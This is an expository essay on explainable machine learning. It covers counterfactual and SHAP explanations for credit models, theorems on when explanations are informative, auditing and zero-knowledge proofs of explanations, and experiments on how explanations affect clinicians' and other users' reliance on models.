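The size of a change might be measured by the amount of money the applicant has to save, the number of facts she has to change, or a mixture. The measure should reflect how hard the changes are for real people, but software often uses geometric distance. For the refused applicant, the counterfactual under the floor model is to add 10 thousand in savings, which makes the total exactly 10 thousand. Under the window model, it is to add 14 thousand. The counterfactual therefore distinguishes two models whose SHAP explanations are identical.

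Wachter and colleagues also suggested turning the two aims into a single quantity to minimise:

ℓ(h(x + δ), y) + λθ(δ)

Here ℓ is a penalty for missing the desired outcome, and λ sets how heavily the change itself is penalized relative to ℓ. If the model has slopes, a program can reduce this quantity step by step by following its slope. For decision trees, programs often use evolutionary methods, which alter candidate solutions at random and keep the better ones.

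These searches usually find a change that works but do not guarantee that it is the smallest. A program might tell the applicant to save 15 thousand under either model. The advice would be correct in both cases, but she could no longer tell the models apart, and under the floor model she would save 5 thousand more than she needed. The nearest counterfactual is more informative because it implies that no smaller change would have worked.

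Finding the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, can be very difficult. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the known results and reports that the task is computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most kinds of single model. The exceptions include single decision trees and monotonic models, in which raising a given feature can push the decision in only one direction. "Hard" means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in every case as the number of features grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Under certain assumptions, the paper adds, even getting within a fixed factor of the smallest change is hard. These results don't excuse every lender from finding the nearest counterfactual, because a bank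 whose model uses only a dozen yes-or-no features can still try all 4,096 combinations.

Artelt and colleagues also discuss semi-factual explanations, which describe changes that would have made no difference. For the window model, one such explanation is "Even with savings of 13 thousand we would have refused you." An applicant who was told this would know not to stop saving at 13 thousand.

If a counterfactual explanation is that a loan applicant would have been approved with more savings, it can become out of date while she saves, because the bank may retrain its model. One proposed remedy is to look for a change that would work under every plausible later version of the model, but someone has to decide which versions are plausible. The usual method of computing counterfactuals also ignores how one change causes others. It treats savings as if they could rise alone, but an applicant who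 takes a second job to save more also changes her income and working hours.

### When an explanation rules anything out

The impossibility theorem concerns particular questions, such as whether more savings help. A more general question is whether an explanation provides any useful information about the function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; also circulated as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*) defines informativeness by what the explanation lets its recipient rule out.

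Before she gets an explanation, the applicant knows her score and perhaps the type of model, for example a decision tree with at most six questions. Many functions of that type would give her that score. An explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Ruling out a few odd functions isn't enough, so Günther and colleagues require the remaining set to be less flexible than the original one. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit pure noise.

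To calculate it, one draws n cases at random, tosses a coin to label each case +1 or −1, and picks the function in the set F that fits the labels best. The average fit over many repetitions is the complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)]

The σᵢ are the coin tosses. Suppose two cases are drawn and the functions return +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. If the set can produce every pattern of decisions, it contains a function that matches both tosses however they land, and the complexity is 1. If an explanation guarantees that one of the two cases is a refusal, the decision in that case matches its toss only half the time, and the complexity falls to 0.5. A set with one function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if the complexity is strictly lower with it than without it.

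This requirement differs from faithfulness. "The model gave you 0.5 because its output for you was 0.5" is faithful, but it rules out nothing the applicant couldn't already rule out. For a tree with at most three questions, a slope of zero rules out only trees with a step exactly at her values, so the remaining set of trees is as flexible as before.

Günther and colleagues also cover anchors, which are rules about a whole group of cases, such as "applicants with savings below 10 thousand are refused". An anchor may hold without exception or for a stated percentage of the group. Their main results are:

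| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials, straight lines with tiny ripples | Linear functions, and functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth, and sums of one such tree per feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
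| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

Gradients fail because the slope at one point places no limit on a function that can turn sharply right next to it. Although SHAP uses scores from all over the data, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and the scores of people, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact value with her. If the bank records incomes and savings to the cent, almost nobody drawn at random does. A decision tree with no limit on its number of splits can therefore assign any decisions to people who share none of her values, while leaving her SHAP values unchanged.

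The limits of SHAP are most striking in models that sum one decision tree per feature. Because these models are additive, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. But the contribution of a person's income at its current value gives no information about what happens at a slightly different income if the function can jump between the two.

In the last column of the table, the informative explanations either concern a function that can't vary much or make a claim about a whole region. The nearest counterfactual makes a claim about a region because it guarantees a refusal for everyone closer to the applicant than the recommended change. The provider can add such a claim to any explanation. For example, if the provider states that the gradient hardly changes within a certain distance of the applicant, the gradient becomes informative even for functions that could otherwise turn sharply,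 as long as their slopes are limited. Direct queries also work only if something limits how abruptly the function can change.

The negative results hold even when explanations are honest and calculated exactly. Günther and colleagues assume exact values, and a developer debugging her own model lacks the same information as a customer dealing with a hostile bank.

### What the theorems leave open

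Every real decision tree has a limited depth. One could rewrite even the card-fraud model, with its 250 trees, as a single tree with at most 1,500 questions on any path. Trees of that depth fall into a class for which SHAP is informative, given enough sample cases. But this may be of very little use in practice, because the definition counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and see measuring the amount of information as the obvious next step.

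They nevertheless find it hard to imagine that current methods are suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses, unless the developer vouches that the function is simple or the explanation is stable. This is well supported as a claim about what a recipient may conclude when she knows nothing about the model, but the proofs do not establish it for all complex models in use. Training might usually produce functions that behave sensibly between the cases someone has checked, though somebody would have to measure that for each model. A provider that can show its function is simple may also have less need of a separate explanation.

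It also matters what the explanation is for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* ends by advising readers to define the task precisely and then look for a method that solves it. Queries about a single feature show that this can take little computation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats the task as a decision. For example, a loan officer who wants to know whether an applicant will repay already has the applicant's file and the model's score. A program that computes its explanation from these can't add any information about repayment, so an officer who made perfect use of the file and score would decide equally well without the explanation.

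Real officers aren't ideal, and an explanation might draw their attention to something they overlooked in the file. That benefit depends on the people and has to be measured in experiments with them. The refused applicant, however, is asking about the bank's function, which she can't see, so she can learn something new from an explanation even if the ideal officer would learn nothing about repayment from it.

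### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues (2026) propose that providers add a card to each explanation, listing the conclusions the recipient may draw from the explanation. They identify three assumptions behind a 32-year-old's plan to save another $10,000 over two years.

The first is monotonicity, meaning that saving more than the recommended amount won't hurt. The second is that the counterfactual is stable, so that the advice still works if other facts about her change a little, as when she turns 34. The third is that it is stable around the input, so that people similar to her who make the same change also succeed. If x₀ is the applicant, x_C the recommended profile and t the threshold for approval, the assumptions are:

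- **Monotonicity:** the score stays at or above t if she increases a feature of x_C by any amount.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** there is a lower and an upper limit for each feature, with x_C in between, such that f(x) ≥ t for everyone within the limits.
- **Stability around the input:** there are similar limits around x₀, such that f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) for everyone within them. They are all refused now, and the same change would get them all approved.

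All three hold for the floor model if the bank tells the applicant with no savings to save 15 thousand. The advice is also correct for her under the window model, but she would be refused if she saved 17 thousand. Someone who starts with 3 thousand and saves 15 thousand more would have 18 thousand and also be refused. On a card for the floor model, the bank could promise the applicant approval for savings of 10 thousand or more while she has a steady income. On a card for the window model, an honest bank would have to state that only savings between 14 and 16 thousand count, and most applicants who read that would ask the bank why.

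Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative, in their sense, if and only if it has at least one of the two kinds of stability. Monotonicity alone does not make it informative, because a promise that more savings would also be fine covers only people who match the recommended profile in every other respect.

In one example, which uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data, a refused applicant receives a card with advice to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds for any higher sum as long as she doesn't open a checking account, which she might otherwise have done on the same day. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of her dependants might alter the decision. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below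 100 marks are refused for the same reason and receive the same advice.

Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor using SHAP to explain a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about zero for patients of 53, so the doctor might conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. Günther and colleagues show that the SHAP values for age can rise in this way while the patient's predicted risk falls with age. This can happen because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

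The card deals with this by adding direct queries. It takes patients similar to the one in question, changes the age of each, and plots the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If the two lines are close together, the doctor can read the effect of age from the plot. If they are far apart, she knows not to rely on the explanation, though the card doesn't repair it.

Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature within a region, the model is nearly additive there and the plots approximately describe its behaviour. If at most ε of the variance in each value comes from other features, the mean squared error of the additive approximation is at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. The guarantee therefore weakens as features are added. With twelve features and an ε of 0.0001, which corresponds to a spread of 0.01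 in each SHAP value, the typical error could still be as large as 0.12, enough to move many applicants across a threshold.

A correct card may still disappoint its reader, because its advice may hold only in a tiny region. But the card does state the region's size, which is a strength of the proposal, since the definition of an informative explanation leaves this out. Finding the region is easy for a single decision tree, where the provider can read the limits from the tree's questions, and probably much harder for several hundred trees. The card also describes the model only as it is on the day the card is issued. If the bank replaces the model while the applicant is saving, no calculation can guarantee that the bank will honour the old advice, so she needs the bank to promise that it will.

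Even on that first day, she can't confirm the limits on the card herself, because only the bank can run its function on everyone who falls within them.

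## Whether an explanation can be checked by someone who distrusts the provider

An applicant who can't confirm the limits on her card has to take the bank's word for them, and the bank may not want her to know everything. She could use its explanation in court if it showed that the bank had denied her the loan because of her age. A bank that built its own system also chose the model, the explanation method and that method's settings. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) cites experiments showing that a provider can manipulate explanations to get the ones it wants.

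### The provider's freedom to choose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. A company that develops a program to detect skin cancer wants the same thing as the doctors who will use it, so it has an incentive to look for the most helpful explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail when interests conflict, as they do between a bank and a customer who may sue it.

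The argument starts from the claim that a complicated function has no single true reason for its output, so somebody has to decide what the explanation should measure. The bank decides this, and it also chooses the settings, the comparison data and the model. It can therefore pick the explanation that is hardest to contest and still write nothing false, and an outsider can't prove that a different explanation would have been more correct.

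Experiments on public datasets show how much freedom this gives the bank. In German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations under a single model. Bordt and colleagues compared two models of similar accuracy and found that, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under one also worked under the other. In breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same model trained on random labels, so someone who saw only the explanations might not have noticed that the second model had learned nothing.

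People often come to trust an expert because they have had years to compare his advice with what happened. An applicant refused by a bank gets one letter and may never deal with the bank again, so the bank risks little by misleading her.

The argument shows that banks have an opportunity to mislead, but not how often they use it. A regulator could also remove much of their freedom by prescribing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, although the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues exempted cooperative uses from their criticism. They expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this.

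The conclusion that local post-hoc explanations are "either trivial or harmful" in adversarial settings is too sweeping. An explanation such as "You would have been approved with savings of 10 thousand" is useful to the applicant if it is true, but it is difficult for her to find out whether it is.

### What one applicant can check, and what two can

She can at least check what the bank claims about her. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) describes a similar check by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, who ran automated TikTok accounts and read the platform's explanations for the videos it recommended. The researchers knew what their accounts had done, so they could see that many of the explanations were incompatible with it.

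A false reason is harder to detect when the facts in it are true. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the provider to a bouncer who turns a guest away from a club and blames his white shoes. The guest is wearing white shoes, so what he can see is consistent with the explanation. But the shoes are the real reason only if the bouncer turns away everyone who wears white shoes, and the guest can't check that from his own case.

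Le Merrer and Trédan prove that one person with one explanation can never expose a false reason of this sort, because some rule that uses only permitted facts will always fit the decision she received. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on those facts would give her that decision.

The guest's position improves as soon as he sees somebody else walk in wearing white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted fact but receive different decisions. Suppose a bank claims to consider only income and savings:

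| Applicant | Steady income | Savings | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | 8 thousand | 61 | Refused, "savings below 10 thousand" |
| Ben | Yes | 8 thousand | 35 | Approved |

Anna and Ben have the same income and savings, so the bank could not have refused her and approved him using a single rule based only on those two facts. This doesn't prove that the bank used age, because Anna might be on a blacklist, or the bank might have changed its model between the two applications. But the bank's explanation must be incomplete, and Anna can demand the rest.

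How much Ben's case helps Anna depends on how the bank worded its reason. If the bank had written only that low savings "counted against" her, and had never said which facts it uses, Ben's approval would not contradict anything the bank said. An applicant who distrusts the bank should therefore ask for a reason stated as a general rule, because a single exception can refute it.

Every decision function that depends on a forbidden fact produces at least one incoherent pair, but finding it can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and gave applicants other people's values for employment, age, foreign status, and sex and personal status (one combined feature). Changing all four altered 4.25 percent of the decisions, and changing only sex and personal status altered 0.27 percent. If each test has a probability p of revealing a contradiction,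 n independent tests reveal at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99 percent confidence takes between 160 and 2,555 pairs. Their rates give those numbers for 99.9 percent confidence, and 107 to about 1,700 pairs are enough for 99 percent. That is still far too many for Anna but manageable for a regulator, provided the bank doesn't limit the number of queries. A search that finds nothing makes discrimination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

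### How many records a group would need

Anna could join other customers and pool their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many records such a group, or an auditor working for it, would need to estimate how well a bank's explanations match its decisions. They treat an explanation as a simple rule meant to hold within a region, for example that the bank refuses everyone with savings below 10 thousand. The auditor checks the rule by counting how often the bank's decisions on other people in the region break it.

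Checking an explanation against other applicants' records requires some of those applicants to fall in the region it covers. If that region contains 1 percent of all applicants, a pool of 1,000 records will include about ten of them. If it contains one applicant in a million, the pool will almost certainly include nobody who can confirm or refute the explanation.

The auditor first sets γ, the share of errors within a region that she will tolerate, and then estimates what share of the explanations exceed it. Let λ be the share of applicants in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a procedure that needs, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

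1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

records, where ε₁ is the precision with which she applies the limit γ and ε₂ is the precision of her final estimate. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.1, this comes to about 40,000 records if λ is 1 percent and 400 million if λ is one in a million. No cleverer procedure would help much. They also prove that, for any auditor, some model and set of explanations exist for which a number of records well below roughly 1/λ gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

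The region in which an explanation is supposed to hold can become extremely small when a model uses many features. In one constructed example, either a straight-line explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region, or the region covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion. Real credit data may not look like this, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few columns. Their results don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value doesn't come with such a region.

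They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy. Pooling is still useful, since Anna and Ben needed only two records to refute the bank's account. A consumer organisation can catch a bank in a contradiction, but it usually can't certify that its explanations are sound.

### Query access

An auditor who can submit invented applications doesn't have to wait for someone like Ben. She can enter Anna's details, change the age and compare the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, and that such access works for any type of model and carries fewer risks for the provider than handing over the model.

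Bordt and colleagues think an examiner with query access should ignore the bank's explanations. She could test the function for discrimination directly, with data and methods she chose herself. *XAudit* (2022) reports, however, that explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries needed for an audit, though not always the number in the worst case. It leaves incorrect explanations to future research, so the reduction applies only if the auditor can believe the bank's explanations.

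She can still use the bank's explanation to decide what to test. If the bank claims that Anna would have succeeded with savings of 10 thousand, two queries, one at that amount and one just below it, will show whether the decision changes there.

The results of such tests are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice only if the bank answers the auditor with the model it uses for customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the match as guaranteed without that condition, but Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by behaving differently than they did on the road. Results can also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid for only a short time.

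### Access to the model and its data

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. An auditor with access to a model's internals can sometimes prove what she could otherwise only test with queries. If she has the bank's decision trees, she can read every savings threshold in them, so she won't miss a narrow band of refusals that lies between two of her queries. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on exact Shapley values, and she could check the bank's reported values against them. If she also has the training data, she can retrain the model to see how much the bank's choices affected the outcome.

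Source code is of limited use for checking an explanation. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that the code of a machine learning system contains the method of learning, while the rule that makes the decisions comes from the data. Bordt and colleagues stress that even an auditor with the code, the model and the data can't determine which explanation is correct, because several defensible ones remain. She may also lack the staff to examine a system that a large team spent years building.

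Banks would resist giving the public this much access, but an auditor could inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement, or a court could supervise the disclosure, and only the findings would be published. Anna would then have to trust the auditor instead of the bank, and the auditor can't tell whether the model she received is the one used to refuse Anna in March.

### Committing to a model in advance

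Kroll and colleagues observe that however much an organisation discloses, people can still doubt whether it used its published rule in their own case. A traveller searched at an airport may wonder whether officials chose him by the rule or on a whim. They use the term procedural regularity for decisions that follow announced rules, applied consistently in each case, and they show how to redesign the American visa lottery so that the government could prove its decisions met this standard.

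One tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before a bank accepts any applications, it runs its model through a public mathematical procedure and publishes the resulting short string of characters. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the bank can't feasibly find a different model that would produce the same string. If a court later orders the bank to hand over its model, an expert can repeat the procedure. A matching string shows that the bank handed over the model it had committed to.

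Customers can use commitments too. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system in which they give the auditor commitments to their queries, so the provider can't alter its records of those queries before the audit.

*accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the article by Kroll and colleagues, recommends that policymakers specify invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for every input. For a lender, an invariant might be that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. To check this, an overseer needs only proof of the invariant, so the rest of the model can stay secret.

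### Proving a calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, while a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a weighted sum to the model's scores for similar cases. The bank proves that it holds a model that matches its published commitment and that LIME, run correctly on this model, gives the explanation in Anna's letter. The procedure has five steps:

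1. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number. It also publishes or commits to LIME's settings.
2. Anna sends her details with a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which similar cases LIME generates, so the bank can't select convenient ones.
3. The bank runs the model on these cases and proves that the results are correct.
4. It fits the weighted sum and proves that the fit is close to the best possible one.
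5. Anna's computer checks the proof.

The fourth step avoids repeating the whole search for the best fit inside the proof, which would be slow. LIME looks for the weights w with the smallest error l(w). A companion formula g gives values that are never higher than that smallest error. If the bank shows that l(w) − g ≤ ε for its weights, then their error is within ε of the smallest possible, and Anna doesn't need to know how the bank found them.

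Yadav and colleagues also tested BorderLIME. Ordinary LIME gives an empty explanation if all the similar cases receive the same decision, so BorderLIME first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. For small neural networks, the average costs for comparable versions were:

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
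| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

The most computationally demanding version of ordinary LIME took about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, with a proof of 13 kilobytes. That is acceptable for a loan refusal, which can wait a few minutes. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, the random forests in the study had five or six trees, and the server had 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. The card-fraud model described earlier has 250 trees and must finish within 200 milliseconds, so a proof could only follow later, and these experiments don't establish how much time and computing power it would need.

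### What a valid proof leaves unproved

In the two-fact example, LIME gives the refused applicant's savings a weight of 0 if it generates only cases with savings below 5 thousand. The bank could prove that it calculated this 0 correctly, with the committed model and the published settings, but she still wouldn't know that savings of 10 thousand would get her the loan. BorderLIME would probably do better. A proof can't make up for a poor choice of method or settings, and Günther and colleagues showed that even an honest, exact explanation may reveal almost nothing about a complex model.

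Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the bank may have corrupted the model before committing to it. To rule this out, the bank would also have to prove that it trained the model as it claims. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used method for building ensembles of decision trees. But a bank could prove that it followed the training procedure even if the old loan records were inaccurate or unfair to women.

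The proof also covers only the function, so it doesn't apply to a refusal that came from a blacklist. If the bank recorded Anna's savings incorrectly, the proof will be valid for the wrong facts, though she can notice the mistake if she sees which facts went into it. She also has to check that other customers received the same commitment string, because a bank with several models could publish one for each.

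A rule can be applied consistently and still be unreasonable. For example, a bank could prove that it subtracts ten points from everyone whose surname begins with M. Kroll and colleagues treat justifying a rule as a separate problem from showing that an organisation followed it.

A bank could prove something more useful than that it ran LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues mention that a provider could prove, once and in advance, a distance within which changing an applicant's details never changes the decision. Such a guarantee covers a whole region, like the promises on an explanation card. *Certified but Private* (2026) aims to make zero-knowledge proofs of guarantees for neural networks practical at larger scale. If the bank could prove that its committed model approves everyone with a steady income and savings of at least 10 thousand, an applicant could rely on that figure for as long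 as the bank kept the model, without trusting the bank or seeing the model.

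## What explanations do to the judgement of doctors and other users

Even a provably correct explanation may not lead its reader to a better decision. Doctors are supposed to use a program's explanations to decide when to trust its predictions. If an explanation shows that the program predicted pneumonia mainly because the patient is old, the doctor should disregard the prediction and go by the symptoms.

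Let p be the share of cases in which the program is right, a the probability that the user decides correctly when it is right, and r the probability that she decides correctly when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)r

A useful explanation raises either a, the rate at which a doctor accepts correct advice, or r, the rate at which she rejects wrong advice, without lowering the other. A merely persuasive explanation makes her agree more often whatever the program recommends, so a rises and r falls. If the program is right 84 percent of the time, an explanation that raises a by 2 percentage points and lowers r by 10.5 leaves her overall accuracy unchanged. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that she had become worse at catching the program's mistakes. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024),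 participants received only correct advice, so the positive result concerns only a.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a program when one's own judgement would have been better. A common measure of how far advice moves people is the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's estimate and u₂ the person's final one. Someone who values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees the model's figure of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million has given the model's figure a weight of 0.75. This is sensible if the model's figure was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate, and over-reliance otherwise. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore compare the person's first estimate and the model's estimate with the truth. They count over-reliance when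 a person relies on a worse estimate than her own, and under-reliance when she fails to rely on a better one. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people agree with the program when it is wrong.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Comprehension differs from trust, and one way to test it is to ask a person to predict what the model will do in a new case. Measuring trust or comprehension is not a substitute for measuring the accuracy of decisions.

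### The JAMA experiment of 2023

Regulatory guidance in the United States had suggested that explanations could protect clinicians from biased models. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states completed an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure.

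The Hospitalist reported that each clinician read nine case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no AI advice and served as a baseline, six included a model's ratings, and one included advice from an imaginary colleague.

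Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A random group of 226 clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the ratings. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

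Without AI, the clinicians were right in about 73 percent of their assessments. The ratings changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Most of that harm, at least without heat maps, came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have, which lowered their specificity. Jabbour said her team had expected clinicians to notice that the models were looking at the wrong parts of the X-ray. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, she suggests a reason: a clinician has to understand both what a heat map conveys and the particular map in front of her.

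The heat maps failed to alert doctors to the biased models' faults, even though the faults were meant to be obvious. The experiment does not show that explanations make doctors more gullible, as is sometimes claimed, because accuracy with the biased models was, if anything, slightly higher with heat maps than without. The experiment was also an online survey, so its results may not apply to hospital wards, and specialists who work with images every day might have understood the maps better.

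### Where a heat map points

Nicolson and colleagues note that heat maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on. Ghassemi and colleagues made this objection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A doctor may therefore see the right part of an X-ray highlighted without knowing why. If the map for a pneumonia prediction highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch that suggests infection, to the outline of the heart, or to a flaw in the image. The doctor is likely to assume it was the cloudy patch, because that is what she would have looked for herself.

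A heat map is more informative when it highlights something that can't be a symptom. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the others, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. They also trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was almost always right. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, particularly a metal marker that technicians place there when they take an X-ray. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found similar shortcuts in models for detecting COVID-19.

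Unlike the clinicians in the JAMA experiment, these researchers were looking for a fault, could compare heat maps from many patients, and could test their suspicion on images from other hospitals. Heat maps can therefore help a developer find a shortcut even if they don't protect a doctor who sees one patient at a time. But a map with nothing suspicious in it doesn't show that the model is free of shortcuts. Nicolson and colleagues cite evidence that explanations often fail to reveal shortcuts, and that some methods produce maps that don't depend on the model they are meant to explain.

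### Apartment prices and beer reviews

Experiments with simpler tasks show more clearly why explanations fail. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either eight features or only two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every group, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

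In the first of four experiments, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model predicted the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than they did. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same results.

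Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual layout nearly removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

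Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In all of them, the program alone did better than people working with it, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their results. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1 percent of the time on their own and 74.6 percent with the program's help, but the program alone scored 87.0 percent.

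Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the program did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The program got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions right.

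On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent. When they saw the program's answer and how confident it was, they scored 89 percent, which was better than either did alone. When the words that had influenced the program were also highlighted, they scored 88 percent, which was not a significant change. Highlights chosen by a human were not significantly better than those chosen by software.

Bansal and colleagues then looked separately at the cases in which the program was right and wrong. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as you would expect if explanations persuade people to accept its answer either way. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the program was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes on these reviews without help,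 so they may have learned to rely on it less.

### Clinical experiments since 2023

Most later clinical experiments have found that explanations add little to the benefit doctors get from a model's predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that AI support raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent, but that adding explanations made no significant difference. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, though only 34 of them improved, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with a model's predictions and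 then to 88.5 percent with heat maps, a further gain small enough to be due to chance.

In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw which earlier images the model had found similar. This further improvement was not significant, but ten participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The clinicians responded very differently to the explanations. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69. When clinicians saw explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so explanations don't always make people too compliant.

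In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

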